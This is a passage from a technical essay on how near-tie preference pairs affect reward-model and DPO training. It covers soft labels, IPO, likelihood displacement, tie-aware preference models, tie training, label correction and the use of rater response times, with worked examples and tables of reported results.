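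The choice of test also affects the result, because checking a reward model against single human choices barely reveals an improvement on near ties. At a gap of 0.1, a model that always identifies the better output will match 52.5 percent of raters' choices, compared with 50 percent for a model that guesses. Better predictions on close pairs could still mean the model has learned the right weights, but the benefit would show up mainly on other pairs.

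To isolate the effect of near ties, researchers would need enough votes on each pair to estimate its preference gap without relying on the model they are training. They could then train one model on pairs with small gaps and another on pairs with larger gaps, using the same number of new human labels and outputs that differ by similar amounts. Testing near-duplicate and trade-off pairs separately would show whether a poor result came from the small preference gap or from outputs too alike to teach the model much.

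## What near-tie labels do when a model is trained on them

Training on near ties can go badly even if raters judge them carefully, because a hard label records which output the rater preferred but not by how much. Fisher information describes how much the best possible estimator could learn from a set of labels, but a language model learns in small steps, and the loss determines the size and direction of each step.

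### The push from one label

Write m for the reward gap between A and B that the model currently predicts, and y for the label, which is 1 if A won and 0 if B won. The derivative of the standard penalty with respect to m is

σ(m) − y

At m = 0, training pushes m towards whichever output won, with a strength of 0.5 however large the true gap between the outputs is. Every prediction is 50 percent when DPO training begins, so a vote for "red" over "green" initially pushes the model as hard as a vote for a correct proof over nonsense.

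How well the pushes agree, however, depends on the true gap. Suppose 400 labels arrive on pairs of the same kind while the model still predicts 50 percent. If the true gap is 2, the pushes add up to about 152 in the right direction, and chance moves that total by only 6 or 7. If the true gap is 0.1, they add up to about 10, and chance also moves the total by about 10, so early in training a batch of near ties pushes the model largely at random.

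Near ties become more useful once a model has started to overrate something. If other labels have led it to predict a gap of 1 for a trade-off pair that is really tied, each new label on that pair pushes the prediction back towards zero by 0.23 on average. These labels would correct the overweighted brevity in the earlier example. But a DPO run that starts with every gap at zero and makes one pass over the data may never overshoot far enough for the correction to matter much.

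### Memorising a vote that could have gone either way

A soft label replaces y with an estimated probability of winning. For a pair with a true gap of 0.1, the right soft label is 0.525.

| Predicted gap | Push from a hard label for A | Push from a soft label of 0.525 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50, wider | 0.025, wider |
| 0.1 | 0.475, wider | none |
| 1 | 0.27, wider | 0.21, narrower |
| 3 | 0.05, wider | 0.43, narrower |

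The soft label stops the prediction at the true gap. The hard label keeps widening it, more and more slowly but without end.

Many hard labels can have the same effect as one soft label. If 1,000 raters judge the pair and 525 choose A, the gradients from their labels cancel out at a predicted gap of 0.1. The same happens if the model has to treat thousands of similar pairs alike. But many preference datasets have one label per pair, and a large model can fit each pair separately, so it can become certain about a pair based on one vote.

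*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) argues that DPO can overfit to a few unanimous labels. In its example, people prefer one output 80 percent of the time, but the dataset has only a few labels and all of them favour that output. With three labels, this would happen about half the time. The DPO loss is then lowest when the model never produces the losing output, however heavily the developer penalises drift from the reference model. A separate reward model has the same problem in theory, because only an infinite gap between the two outputs' rewards fits unanimous labels perfectly. In practice, developers regularise reward models, which keeps the gap finite. DPO skips the reward model and so loses this protection.

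Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), gives the model a finite target. The target concerns the odds of producing one output rather than the other, compared with the same odds in the reference model. For a single pair, the loss is lowest when the logarithm of that ratio equals

(2p − 1) / (2τ)

where p is the share of labels for the first output and τ is the strength of the penalty for drift. A lone hard label makes p equal to 1, so the target is 0.5/τ. With p at its true value of 0.525, the target would be 0.025/τ. IPO therefore limits how far one vote on a near tie can move the model, but the limit is still 20 times too far.

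### When the preferred answer also loses probability

The DPO loss depends only on how likely the preferred answer is relative to the rejected one, so a model can lower it by making both less likely, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls by a larger factor. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls a drop in the preferred answer's probability "likelihood displacement". The drop is harmless if the probability moves to answers that are just as good, but in some of the paper's experiments it moved to answers with the opposite meaning.

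A language model scores each candidate word by combining its internal state with a list of numbers for that word. Suppose, for simplicity, that each word has only one number, which measures how affirmative it is, and that training teaches the model to prefer "No" to "Never". Since "No" is more affirmative than "Never", training moves the internal state in the affirmative direction, which raises the score of "Yes" the most.

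| Word | Affirmativeness | Probability at the start | After a push of 1 | After a push of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | +1 | 5% | 29% | 75% |
| No | −1 | 90% | 70% | 25% |
| Never | −2 | 5% | 1% | 0.2% |

The odds of "No" against "Never" rise from 18:1 to about 133:1, so the loss falls throughout, but the model ends up answering "Yes".

Razin and colleagues observed this in real models trained on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell, in the worst case, from 85 to 1 percent, and "Yes" was among the words that became more likely. They then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on a safety benchmark fell from 74.4 to 33.4 percent.

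Their analysis traces the effect to pairs with similar internal representations. If h⁺ and h⁻ are the sums of the model's internal vectors over the preferred and rejected answers, their similarity score is

⟨h⁺, h⁻⟩ − ‖h⁺‖²

that is, the inner product of the two sums minus the squared length of the first. Removing the pairs with high scores prevented the loss of refusals, and did so better than adding a term to the loss that rewards the preferred answer directly.

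Likelihood displacement is therefore a risk for near-duplicate pairs, but not for near ties in general. The two maths solutions that differ by one minus sign would be at risk despite their large reward gap. A trade-off pair, by contrast, can have no reward gap and very different representations. *Ambiguity Awareness Optimization* (2025) changes how much weight the loss gives to passages that are identical or similar in both answers, without changing the labels. It outperformed DPO by up to 8.9 points on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark and 15 points on Arena-Hard.

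### Training on pairs with small score gaps

Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter—If You Train Them Right*, sorted the answer pairs in UltraFeedback into three groups by the difference between the two answers' AI-assigned ratings. They trained Llama-3-8B by DPO on 5,000 pairs from each group and tested the resulting models on AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares a model's answers to 805 requests with those of GPT-4-Turbo. Models trained on pairs with smaller gaps had lower win rates. On the small-gap pairs, the loss also fell more slowly and the model separated the two answers less clearly.

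Wrong labels could explain this. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) reports that people agree with UltraFeedback's AI-generated preferences only 59 to 68 percent of the time, and that the AI rater often gave both answers the same score. But the loss could produce the same pattern even with correct labels. Pang and colleagues set β, the factor that converts log-odds into reward in DPO, to 0.01. With that β, a predicted gap of 0.1 requires the odds between the two answers to change by a factor of about 22,000, and over that change the push from a hard label weakens only from 0.5 to 0.475. The loss therefore pushes the model almost as hard to separate two nearly equal answers as to separate a good one from a bad one.

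An experiment with image models helps separate the two explanations. In *Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) generated four images for each prompt and scored them with the reward model ImageReward. They then ran DPO on the pair with the largest gap, the pair with the smallest gap, or all six pairs. The largest gaps gave the fastest learning and the best result, the smallest gaps gave slow improvement, and using all six pairs fell in between. Because the scores determined the labels, no label contradicted them. Training on close pairs can therefore work poorly even without rater errors, although ImageReward's scores may differ from people's preferences.

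The image experiment has the same weakness as the comparison of selection rules in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, because output quality changed along with the gap. Chen and colleagues describe four images with scores of 0.9, 0.1, 0.07 and 0.05. The pair with the largest gap includes the one good image, while training on the pair with the smallest gap teaches the model to prefer one poor image to another.

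Pang and colleagues tested whether overall quality matters by running DPO on 2,000 pairs in which both answers had the same rating, either high or low.

| Training data | Llama-3-8B win rate | Mistral-7B win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 10.2% | 1.2% |
| Equal ratings, both high | 6.3% | 2.4% |
| Equal ratings, both low | 7.6% | 1.9% |
| Full dataset | 16.8% | 4.7% |

Quality made little difference. Training on equally rated pairs made Llama worse and Mistral slightly better, so even these pairs had no consistent effect. The comparison with the full dataset is uneven because the full dataset has about 30 times as many pairs.

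Likelihood displacement alone does not seem to explain the poor results either. When the researchers used the similarity score from *Unintentional Unalignment* to drop the most similar 10 percent of UltraFeedback pairs, the win rate fell from 16.8 to 13.9 percent. Dropping half the pairs lowered it to 11.9 percent. Three modified losses meant to prevent displacement also did worse than plain DPO, with win rates between 4 and 8.5 percent. Better tuning might have improved these results, but if displacement were the main problem, at least one of these five remedies should have helped.

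### Dropping difficult pairs

In an earlier study, *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tried to tell reversed labels from weak preferences. They trained several reward models on the same data and measured the strength of each preference as the average score gap in favour of the recorded winner. A clearly negative strength suggests a reversed label, and a strength near zero suggests a close pair. Training a new reward model on the most negative pairs made it worse at predicting held-out preferences, and reversing their labels helped. Training on the pairs near zero improved its predictions very little.

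Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, argue that difficult pairs hurt DPO for a different reason: they exceed what the model can learn. They split the data in half, trained a model on each half, and measured its loss on the other half. They did this three times and ranked the pairs by average loss. Dropping the half of UltraFeedback with the highest loss raised Mistral-7B's AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 12.5 to 28.9 percent and Llama-3-8B's from 15.5 to 25.3 percent. Shuffling the remaining pairs worked about as well as presenting them from easy to hard, so most of the gain came from leaving pairs out.

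They measure difficulty by the loss rather than by how small the reward gap is. The loss is moderate when the model predicts 50 percent and highest when it assigns a high probability to the answer that lost. The top-ranked pairs are therefore those where the model's prediction contradicts the label, not those where it is close to 50 percent. These may include clear pairs with reversed labels, pairs with a large but subtle difference, and near ties where the vote happened to go against the model's prediction.

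Gao and colleagues tested whether label errors explained the harm. They reversed the labels on the hardest 40 percent of pairs in a smaller dataset, and performance still dropped when training reached those pairs. On UltraFeedback, reversing the labels that a strong reward model classified as wrong raised win rates by only 0.4 to 0.6 points.

The first test is good evidence that most of the difficult labels were not backwards, but we would expect the same result if many of them were close to random. Reversing a group of labels helps only if more than half of them were wrong. If 30 percent were wrong, 70 percent will be wrong afterwards. For pairs with a gap of 0.1, reversal raises the share of labels that favour the worse answer from 47.5 to 52.5 percent, which would hardly affect training.

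The small gain from targeted reversal is harder to explain by label error alone, though the reward model may have missed many of the errors. Other results suggest that wrong labels cause some of the damage. *When Data is the Algorithm* reports that dropping pairs whose labels conflicted with a reward model's scores improved Llama and Qwen models on almost all benchmarks. Besides reversed labels, that filter also removes about half of all near ties, because a reward model's scores will often contradict a nearly random vote. The method in *PLC-DPO* (2026) can reverse suspicious labels or treat pairs as ties, and disabling reversal hurt performance more than disabling the tie option.

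Gao and colleagues also compared three sizes of Qwen 2.5, training each on pairs ordered from easy to hard. The 3-billion-parameter model did best with the easiest 64 percent of the data, and the 14-billion-parameter model with the easiest 81 percent. Some of the pairs that hurt the small model seem to have contained differences that only the larger one could learn. If label errors were the whole problem, the best cut-off should have been about the same for every size, because a reversed label is wrong for any model. The evidence is limited, because the researchers estimated each optimum by fitting a curve to results from ten runs, and adding harder pairs also meant training for longer. If the larger models simply benefited from longer training, they would also have done best with more of the data.

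Later results for the method vary. With Llama-3-8B, Pang and colleagues found that dropping difficult pairs raised the raw win rate from 16.8 to 30.4 percent, but the length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for the AI judge's bias toward long answers, fell from 9.4 to 8.9 percent. Gao and colleagues had reported gains on both measures, though they acknowledged that their method favours longer responses. With the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3-8B, dropping difficult pairs lowered the raw win rate from 20.3 to 1.1 percent. A drop that large suggests that training failed for another reason, such as settings poorly suited to the model, so it is weak evidence that the missing pairs were valuable.

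### A simulation with choice probabilities near 50 percent

Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025) used a simulation in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* to argue for filtering out ambiguous pairs. Each prompt was a random list of ten numbers, and a formula assigned rewards to two possible actions, with gaps of up to 4. The researchers generated labels from the Bradley-Terry model, but for between 10 and 80 percent of the pairs they replaced the model's probability with a random number between 0.4 and 0.6. They trained a small neural network on these labels and tested it on clean data. The more pairs they altered, the more reward the network lost by choosing the wrong action.

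The altered pairs look like near ties because their choice probabilities are close to 50 percent, but the rewards behind them did not change. An action whose reward is higher by 3 should win 95 percent of the time. After the alteration, it might win 43 percent of the time, but the test still scores it as better by 3. In a true near tie, the rewards themselves are close, so choosing the worse action loses almost no reward.

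The new probabilities average 50 percent and are unrelated to the rewards, so each altered label is a coin toss, and altering 20 percent of the pairs is the same as flipping 10 percent of all labels. The simulation shows that replacing good labels with noise makes a reward model worse, but not that close pairs do. As calculated earlier, a constant flip rate increases the advantage of close pairs over wide ones. A test of near ties would need to leave the labels alone and change the reward gaps in the training pairs.

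The paper's theory has a similar limit. It proves that the regret of a learned reward, meaning the reward lost by following it, is at most a constant times

(squared estimation error)^(1/(3 − 2α))

where α is between 0 and 1 and is higher when fewer prompts have a close contest between the best action and another. Ignoring the constant, a squared error of 0.001 gives a bound of 0.1 when α is near 0, 0.03 when α is 0.5, and 0.001 when α is near 1. Clear preferences help because an imperfect estimate still ranks widely separated actions correctly. But α describes the prompts that the model will face. Removing close pairs from the training data does not change those prompts, and it may make the estimation error larger.

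### Experiments that kept the close pairs

Pang and colleagues' method, MixDPO, first runs DPO on all but the 7,387 pairs with the smallest gaps. It then trains the model to imitate the preferred answers from those pairs, as in ordinary fine-tuning, and ignores the rejected ones. This removes the pressure to separate two similar answers. It also avoids likelihood displacement, because imitating an answer can only raise its probability.

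| Method, Llama-3-8B | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | 9.4% | 16.8% |
| MixDPO, imitating the closest 7,387 pairs | 14.4% | 36.7% |
| MixDPO, imitating about 18,700 pairs | 6.5% | 25.5% |
| MixDPO, imitating about 30,700 pairs | 3.8% | 2.6% |
| Imitation only, all preferred answers | 0.3% | 1.7% |

A comparison run stopped after the same DPO stage, leaving out the closest pairs. Adding the imitation stage, which used those pairs, gave a notably higher length-controlled win rate and a similar raw win rate, so using close pairs worked better than discarding them in this comparison. On Arena-Hard, however, MixDPO won 16.6 percent of the time, compared with 20.4 percent for ordinary DPO.

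But the result is only weak evidence about the value of the comparisons. Imitation uses only the text of the preferred answer, and if the two answers in a pair are equally good, the rejected one might have worked as well. The researchers could have tested this by imitating the rejected answers from the same close pairs, but they did not. They also note that the imitation stage counteracts preference training's tendency to make answers too long, so the gain may partly reflect shorter answers. The choice of pairs did matter. When they ran DPO on the closest tenth and imitated the next closest tenth instead, the length-controlled win rate fell from 14.4 to 8.7 percent.

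*VA-Judger* (Huang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that people's labels on close pairs can be worth learning from. The researchers trained a reward model for video with sound, first on 4,390 pairs in which one clip came from a clearly better generator, then on pairs that the same generator had made from the same prompt with different random seeds. In a pilot study, an AI judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched people's choices on 80 percent of the easy pairs but only 60 percent of the close ones, so people labeled all 9,146 close pairs.

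Gemini wrote an explanation for each close pair, and the fine-tuning stage kept only the 4,436 explanations that matched both the person's choice and their reasons for it. This filter probably removed many of the most arbitrary votes. A final stage of reinforcement learning rewarded the model for matching people's choices and reasons.

On 250 new close pairs, the finished model predicted people's choices 66 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for the model it started from. Its accuracy on clips from unfamiliar generators rose from 55 to 63 percent. These gains come from all the training stages together, so it is unclear how much the close pairs contributed. Still, the 66 percent accuracy shows that people's votes on the new pairs were far from random. Even a perfect model could barely beat chance on pairs with a gap of 0.1, and predicting 66 percent of votes requires a typical gap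 of about 0.7 or more. Many pairs that developers discard or keep as "close" may therefore be far from tied.

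## Ways to collect and use judgements of close pairs

Developers who collect judgements of close pairs can ask raters for more than a winner, adjust the labels during training, or choose different pairs.

### Letting raters declare a tie

A tie option is meant to stop raters from guessing when they see no difference. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) builds two older preference models that allow ties into DPO.

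In the Rao-Kupper model, from 1967, the rater perceives the reward gap with some random error and declares a tie unless the perceived gap exceeds a threshold α:

P(A wins) = σ(Δ − α)

P(B wins) = σ(−Δ − α)

P(tie) = (e^(2α) − 1) × P(A wins) × P(B wins)

The Davidson model, from 1970, makes the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ) + 2ν e^(−Δ/2))

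P(tie) = 2ν e^(−Δ/2) × P(A wins)

Here ν controls how common ties are. Chen and colleagues assumed that raters call two equal outputs a tie half the time, which gives α = 1.1 and ν = 1. The last two columns of the table compare the Fisher information in a forced choice with that in a three-way answer under the Rao-Kupper model.

| Reward gap Δ | Ties, Rao-Kupper | Ties, Davidson | Information, forced choice | Information, tie allowed |
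|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.250 | 0.281 |
| 1 | 42% | 47% | 0.197 | 0.273 |
| 2 | 25% | 39% | 0.105 | 0.209 |
| 3 | 11% | 30% | 0.045 | 0.113 |

A tie answer is evidence of a small gap because ties become rarer as the gap grows. Suppose a developer knows that the gap is either 0 or 3, but not which output is ahead. One forced choice cannot help, since each output would win half the time in both cases. Under the Rao-Kupper model, a tie answer multiplies the odds of a gap of 0 over a gap of 3 by 4.4. Ties also help separate indifferent raters from two opposed camps without a second round of labels. Indifferent raters would declare ties 50 percent of the time, while camps with gaps of +3 and −3 would do so only 11 percent of the time.

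The option to declare a tie adds little information at an exact tie and much more at a gap of 3, where ties are more common than votes for the worse output. It can reduce information if raters overuse it. With a threshold of 3, raters would declare a tie for 91 percent of exactly tied pairs and half of the pairs with a gap of 3. The information at an exact tie would fall to 0.086, about a third of what a forced choice provides. In this model, the option helps at an exact tie only if raters use it there less than about 62 percent of the time.

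Discarding ties afterwards can distort the gap estimated from the remaining votes. It does not under the Davidson model, because the ratio of A's wins to B's is still the Bradley-Terry ratio. But under the Rao-Kupper model with α = 1.1, a developer who drops the ties and fits the Bradley-Terry formula will estimate a gap of 0.1 as 0.15.

Chen and colleagues tested both models on translation. For each sentence, they generated 32 translations and scored them with an automatic metric. They used the best and worst as a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores as a tied pair. Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with the higher-scoring translation as the winner, made the translations worse. When they labelled these pairs as ties instead, quality recovered to about the level of training on clear pairs alone, and the translation model stayed closer to its starting point.

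Training with tie labels also helped the model recognise ties. On new pairs, half of them tied, a model trained only on clear pairs identified 33 percent of the ties, while one trained with Rao-Kupper ties identified 72 percent. The second model was less accurate on clear pairs, at 75 percent compared with 87 percent for the first. The experiment shows that the training loss can use ties, but not that people declare them reliably, because a metric supplied the labels.

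*When Labelers Stay Silent*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, reports that training on labels from small AI models that could declare ties produced better models than training on forced choices from larger models or human experts. It concludes that respecting the limits of what a rater can distinguish matters more than using a more capable rater. But the method also sorts ties into "both good" and "both bad", and some of the gain may come from this added information about absolute quality, which a comparison cannot provide.

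Results from people are less encouraging. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, asked 15 experts to compare Chinese paintings on five qualities and let them declare ties. The experts declared ties in between 0 and 25.7 percent of comparisons, and those who declared more ties agreed less with the consensus. The researchers suggest that excessive ties hid real differences.

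That is one explanation, but experts who found the paintings hard to tell apart might have agreed less with the consensus even if they had been forced to choose. The correlation is also weak evidence because there were only five experts per category of painting. Still, it suggests that raters differ in what they mean by a tie, so a developer should estimate a separate threshold for each rater.

*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) describes collecting both ties and forced choices by asking raters who declare a tie to pick a winner anyway. It assumes that these picks are random, which a developer who collects them can check. If the picks consistently favour one output, the raters either notice more than they report or share a bias.

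### Training on known ties

Developers can also train on pairs that they already know to be equally good. In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) call this tie training. They use it to stop models from learning to favor irrelevant features, which can happen even when every label is correct. If better answers are usually longer in the training data, the model learns to favor length, and more data of the same kind will not correct this. Tie training adds pairs that are equal in quality but differ in irrelevant features, with the "winner" chosen at random.

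The random labels work because they contradict whatever irrelevant preference the model has learned. If the model predicts a gap of m on a tied pair, the average push back towards zero is

½ tanh(m/2)

which is the same as the 0.23 calculated earlier for a predicted gap of 1.

The researchers tested this by training a small Llama model to recommend hotels. Price and star rating determined which hotel was better, but irrelevant details such as the street number were almost perfectly correlated with quality in the training data. *tie training can make dpo rlhf trained ais generalize better*, a post about the work, reports the model's accuracy when that correlation stayed the same, disappeared or reversed.

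| Training data | Same | Disappeared | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear preferences only | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With 30% ties that differ little in irrelevant details | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With 30% ties that differ a lot in irrelevant details | 92% | 83% | 87% |

Both sets of ties were the same size, so extra data cannot explain why the second set helped more in the reversed test. The second set has the same advantage over the first that trade-off pairs have over near-duplicates, except that the differences within its pairs don't affect quality.

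In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) asked which ties are worth adding. A tie has no effect if the model already predicts a gap of zero, so one rule that takes little computation is to choose the ties with the largest predicted gaps. Entropy sampling would instead choose those with the smallest. In the experiments, their selection rules reduced reliance on irrelevant features about as much as random selection did, but with fewer ties.

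The main difficulty is finding the ties. *Selective Tie Learning* creates them by changing the irrelevant features of a preferred answer while keeping its quality about the same. This requires knowing which features are irrelevant. The hotel experiment used near ties, so the match does not have to be exact.

### Recording the strength of a preference

When raters grade how much better the winner is, training can treat close pairs differently. Meta did this for Llama 2 in 2023 by adding a margin to the reward model's penalty:

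−log σ(score of winner − score of loser − margin)

In one version of Meta's method, the margin ranged from 3 for pairs rated "significantly better" to 0 for those rated "negligibly better/ unsure". When the model scores two outputs equally, a margin of 3 raises the training push to widen their score gap from 0.5 to 0.95, while a margin of 0 leaves it at 0.5. Close pairs therefore have less relative influence, but training still pushes their scores apart without limit. Meta found that the margin mainly helped on clearly different pairs, and dropped it for Llama 3 because the benefit shrank with more data.

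Another option is to give close pairs less weight. Zhao and colleagues trained an AI model to score paintings from its own earlier comparisons, and reduced the weight of pairs with small estimated gaps. The correlation between its rankings and the experts' rose from 0.660 to 0.709. The model produced the labels itself, so the result may not apply to careful human judgements.

Soft labels based on several raters' votes reduce the risk of memorising one arbitrary vote, but they require more labels per pair. The table shows three ways to allocate 1,000 labels. Its middle three columns assume independent Bradley-Terry votes.

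| Votes per pair | Different pairs | Majority right at a gap of 1 | Majority right at a gap of 0.1 | Unanimous votes at a gap of 0.1 | Equivalent number of labels on separate pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 73% | 52% | 100% | 1,000 |
| 5 | 200 | 88% | 55% | 6% | 714 |
| 25 | 40 | 99% | 60% | almost none | 294 |

The last column is about learning general preferences. Votes on the same pair are partly redundant for this purpose because the pair's peculiarities, such as a factual error in one answer, affect all of them. The column is based on an assumed correlation of 0.1 between votes on the same pair, so 1,000 labels with k votes per pair are equivalent to 1,000 / (1 + 0.1(k − 1)) labels on separate pairs.

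A developer who wants a reward model to generalise should usually collect one judgement on each of many pairs, rather than several on each of fewer pairs. But five votes on a near tie are unanimous only 6 percent of the time, so a soft label based on the vote split usually gives training a finite target for the gap between the two responses' scores. That may justify using fewer pairs if the model is large enough to memorise individual ones. Repeated votes are also useful for test sets, where the developer needs accurate labels for the particular pairs.

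The painting study illustrates why one judgement per pair can be enough. Each expert compared 612 pairs of 50 paintings, so each painting appeared in about 24 comparisons. Rankings based on one expert correlated at 0.86 on average with the five-expert ranking, and rankings based on three experts correlated at 0.95. These figures are somewhat inflated because the experts in each subset also contributed to the full ranking.

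### Correcting labels during training

The method in *PLC-DPO* needs no extra answers from raters. It treats each label as possibly clean, flipped or tied, and uses the model's own predictions to decide between them. For each pair, it calculates

z = (predicted gap in favour of the recorded winner − recent average) / recent standard deviation

With equal starting weights and no rescaling, the weights for clean, flipped and tied are proportional to e^z, e^(−z) and e^(−|z|). The clean part of the loss strengthens the recorded preference, the flipped part reverses it, and the tied part pushes the predicted gap towards zero. Training begins with ordinary DPO. The method corrects a pair only to the extent that one of the three weights exceeds the other two.

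This can detect flips that votes on a single pair could not reveal, because the model's prediction draws on other pairs. It handles ties less precisely. Suppose the predicted gaps average 2, with a standard deviation of 2. If the model correctly predicts 50 percent for a pair, that pair has z = −1, and the formula gives it a weight of 79 percent for flipped and 11 percent for tied.

Measurements show a milder version of this pattern. When the researchers gave a trained model pairs with exactly equal scores, the average weight for "flipped" was 0.194, compared with 0.127 on other pairs. The weight for "tied" was only slightly higher on the equal pairs, at 0.094 compared with 0.084. Treating a tie as flipped can still help, because a partial reversal offsets the ordinary push towards the recorded winner.

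Across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, the method won an average of 60.5 percent of comparisons with ordinary DPO, against 55.5 percent for the next-best method. Its average was 60.7 percent after training on the UltraFeedback dataset and 74.3 percent after training on HH-Golden, but only 50.6 and 50.2 percent after training on two datasets that the researchers considered comparatively clean.

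In one stress test, the researchers reversed 5 to 30 percent of the labels and compared the results with DPO trained on the original labels. On 80 questions, the method still won 62 to 71 percent of the time, while the best alternative won 55 to 65 percent.

Another test replaced up to 30 percent of the pairs with exact ties. The method's lead over DPO trained on the same data grew from 8.3 to 18.5 points, though not steadily. Part of that growth may be due to DPO getting worse. Another AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also preferred the method to DPO, but by a smaller margin on one of two benchmarks, where the method won 56.8 percent of the time.

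The corrections add almost no computing time because they reuse probabilities that DPO already calculates. The larger risk is that the model reinforces its own mistakes. With 20 percent of labels reversed, the average weight given to "flipped" was 0.473 on the reversed labels and 0.197 on the rest, so the method also partly reversed many labels that had not been reversed.

### Choosing pairs that people can answer

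Another approach is to avoid questions that raters are likely to answer unreliably. The response model by Nadagouda and colleagues, described earlier, assumes that people are least reliable when two items are nearly identical or completely different. Their method, Info-Synth, uses this model to construct new pairs instead of searching through existing ones.

One method places the two options on opposite sides of the current estimate of the user's ideal item, along the direction in which that estimate is most uncertain. The model gives each option a 50 percent chance of winning, but the user should have a clear preference if their true ideal lies to one side. As the estimate improves, the best options to compare move closer together.

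This works directly for settings that a developer can vary smoothly, such as a robot's controls. With text, the developer usually has to pick from existing outputs. Choosing the nearest match to each ideal option separately can produce a pair that differs in the wrong direction, so the researchers developed two ways to match the pair as a whole. They tested the approach on simulated preferences, text summaries and a simulated robot. The approach relies on a representation in which distance reflects what users care about, but the embeddings discussed earlier were poor guides to differences in quality.

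### Using response time

People tend to take longer over close choices, so the time they take can reveal the strength of a preference without an extra question. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) uses the drift diffusion model described earlier. On the Bradley-Terry scale, with time in suitable units, the average decision time is

tanh(Δ/2) / (2Δ)

and 0.25 at an exact tie. The numerator is A's share of the votes minus B's. A developer can therefore estimate the gap by dividing that lead by twice the average time. If the rater's stopping rule and the time spent on reading are known, the information in an answer and its timing together equals the average decision time.

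| Reward gap Δ | Decision time compared with a tie | Information from the choice | Information from the choice and its timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 92% | 0.197 | 0.231 |
| 2 | 76% | 0.105 | 0.190 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.045 | 0.151 |

Response times add no information at an exact tie, little for close pairs, and the most when preferences are strong. At a gap of 3, nearly every rater picks the same output, but their speed still shows how strongly they prefer it. A tie is therefore 5.5 times as informative as a gap of 3 when only choices are recorded, but 1.7 times as informative when response times are included.

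Close pairs also take raters longer to judge. The information from a choice and its timing equals the average decision time, so each second of deliberation yields the same amount of information however close the pair is. Close pairs yield more information per second of total rater time only because reading them takes no longer than reading clear pairs.

The researchers tested the approach in simulations based on three datasets of people's choices and response times. Each method had a fixed amount of time to find a person's favourite option. Adding response times reduced errors. Among the methods that used only choices, one that concentrated on close pairs did worse than one that did not seek them out. The close pairs took longer, and the method had to identify them from uncertain estimates.

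Response times are harder to interpret when raters read long texts or work with distractions. A slow answer may mean that the pair was close, that the rater was careful or that the rater left the room. In the legal comparisons described earlier, slower judgements were more accurate, which suggests that response times partly reflected care. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) proposes a training loss that keeps small errors in the estimated timing model from biasing the learned reward, but this loss does not make a distracted rater's times informative.

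### Shared bias and the assumption of a true ranking

Most of these remedies do not correct a bias that raters share. Suppose two outputs are equally good, but all raters lean towards the longer one by 0.5. With the tie option set as above, 48 percent of raters would declare a tie, 35 percent would choose the longer output and 17 percent the shorter. A developer who fits the model would estimate a gap of 0.5, and soft labels and response times would suggest the same false gap.

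Automatically correcting labels can make a bias towards length worse. Once a model has learned to favour length, a correct vote for a shorter answer contradicts its prediction and looks like a flipped label. Tie training can reduce the bias, but only if the developer can find equally good pairs without relying on judges who share it. Those judges will call it a tie when a longer answer is paired with a slightly better short one. According to the post on tie training, the method cannot take a model beyond the best available judgement of quality.

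The remedies also differ in whether they assume a true ranking exists. Reversing a label makes sense only if the rater made a mistake. If 40 percent of people really prefer output B, *PLC-DPO* may treat their votes as mistakes and teach the model that almost everyone prefers A. The Rao-Kupper threshold likewise comes from the idea that raters miss small but real differences, although the formula can also describe people who don't care about such differences.

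Soft labels don't assume a true ranking exists, because the share of votes is useful whether preferences vary or raters make independent mistakes. Info-Synth and the response-time method assume that each person's preferences are consistent, so pooling people with different tastes can make both methods inaccurate. But two opposed camps with gaps of +3 and −3 should take about 60 percent as long to decide as indifferent raters, which a developer could notice by looking at the times separately.
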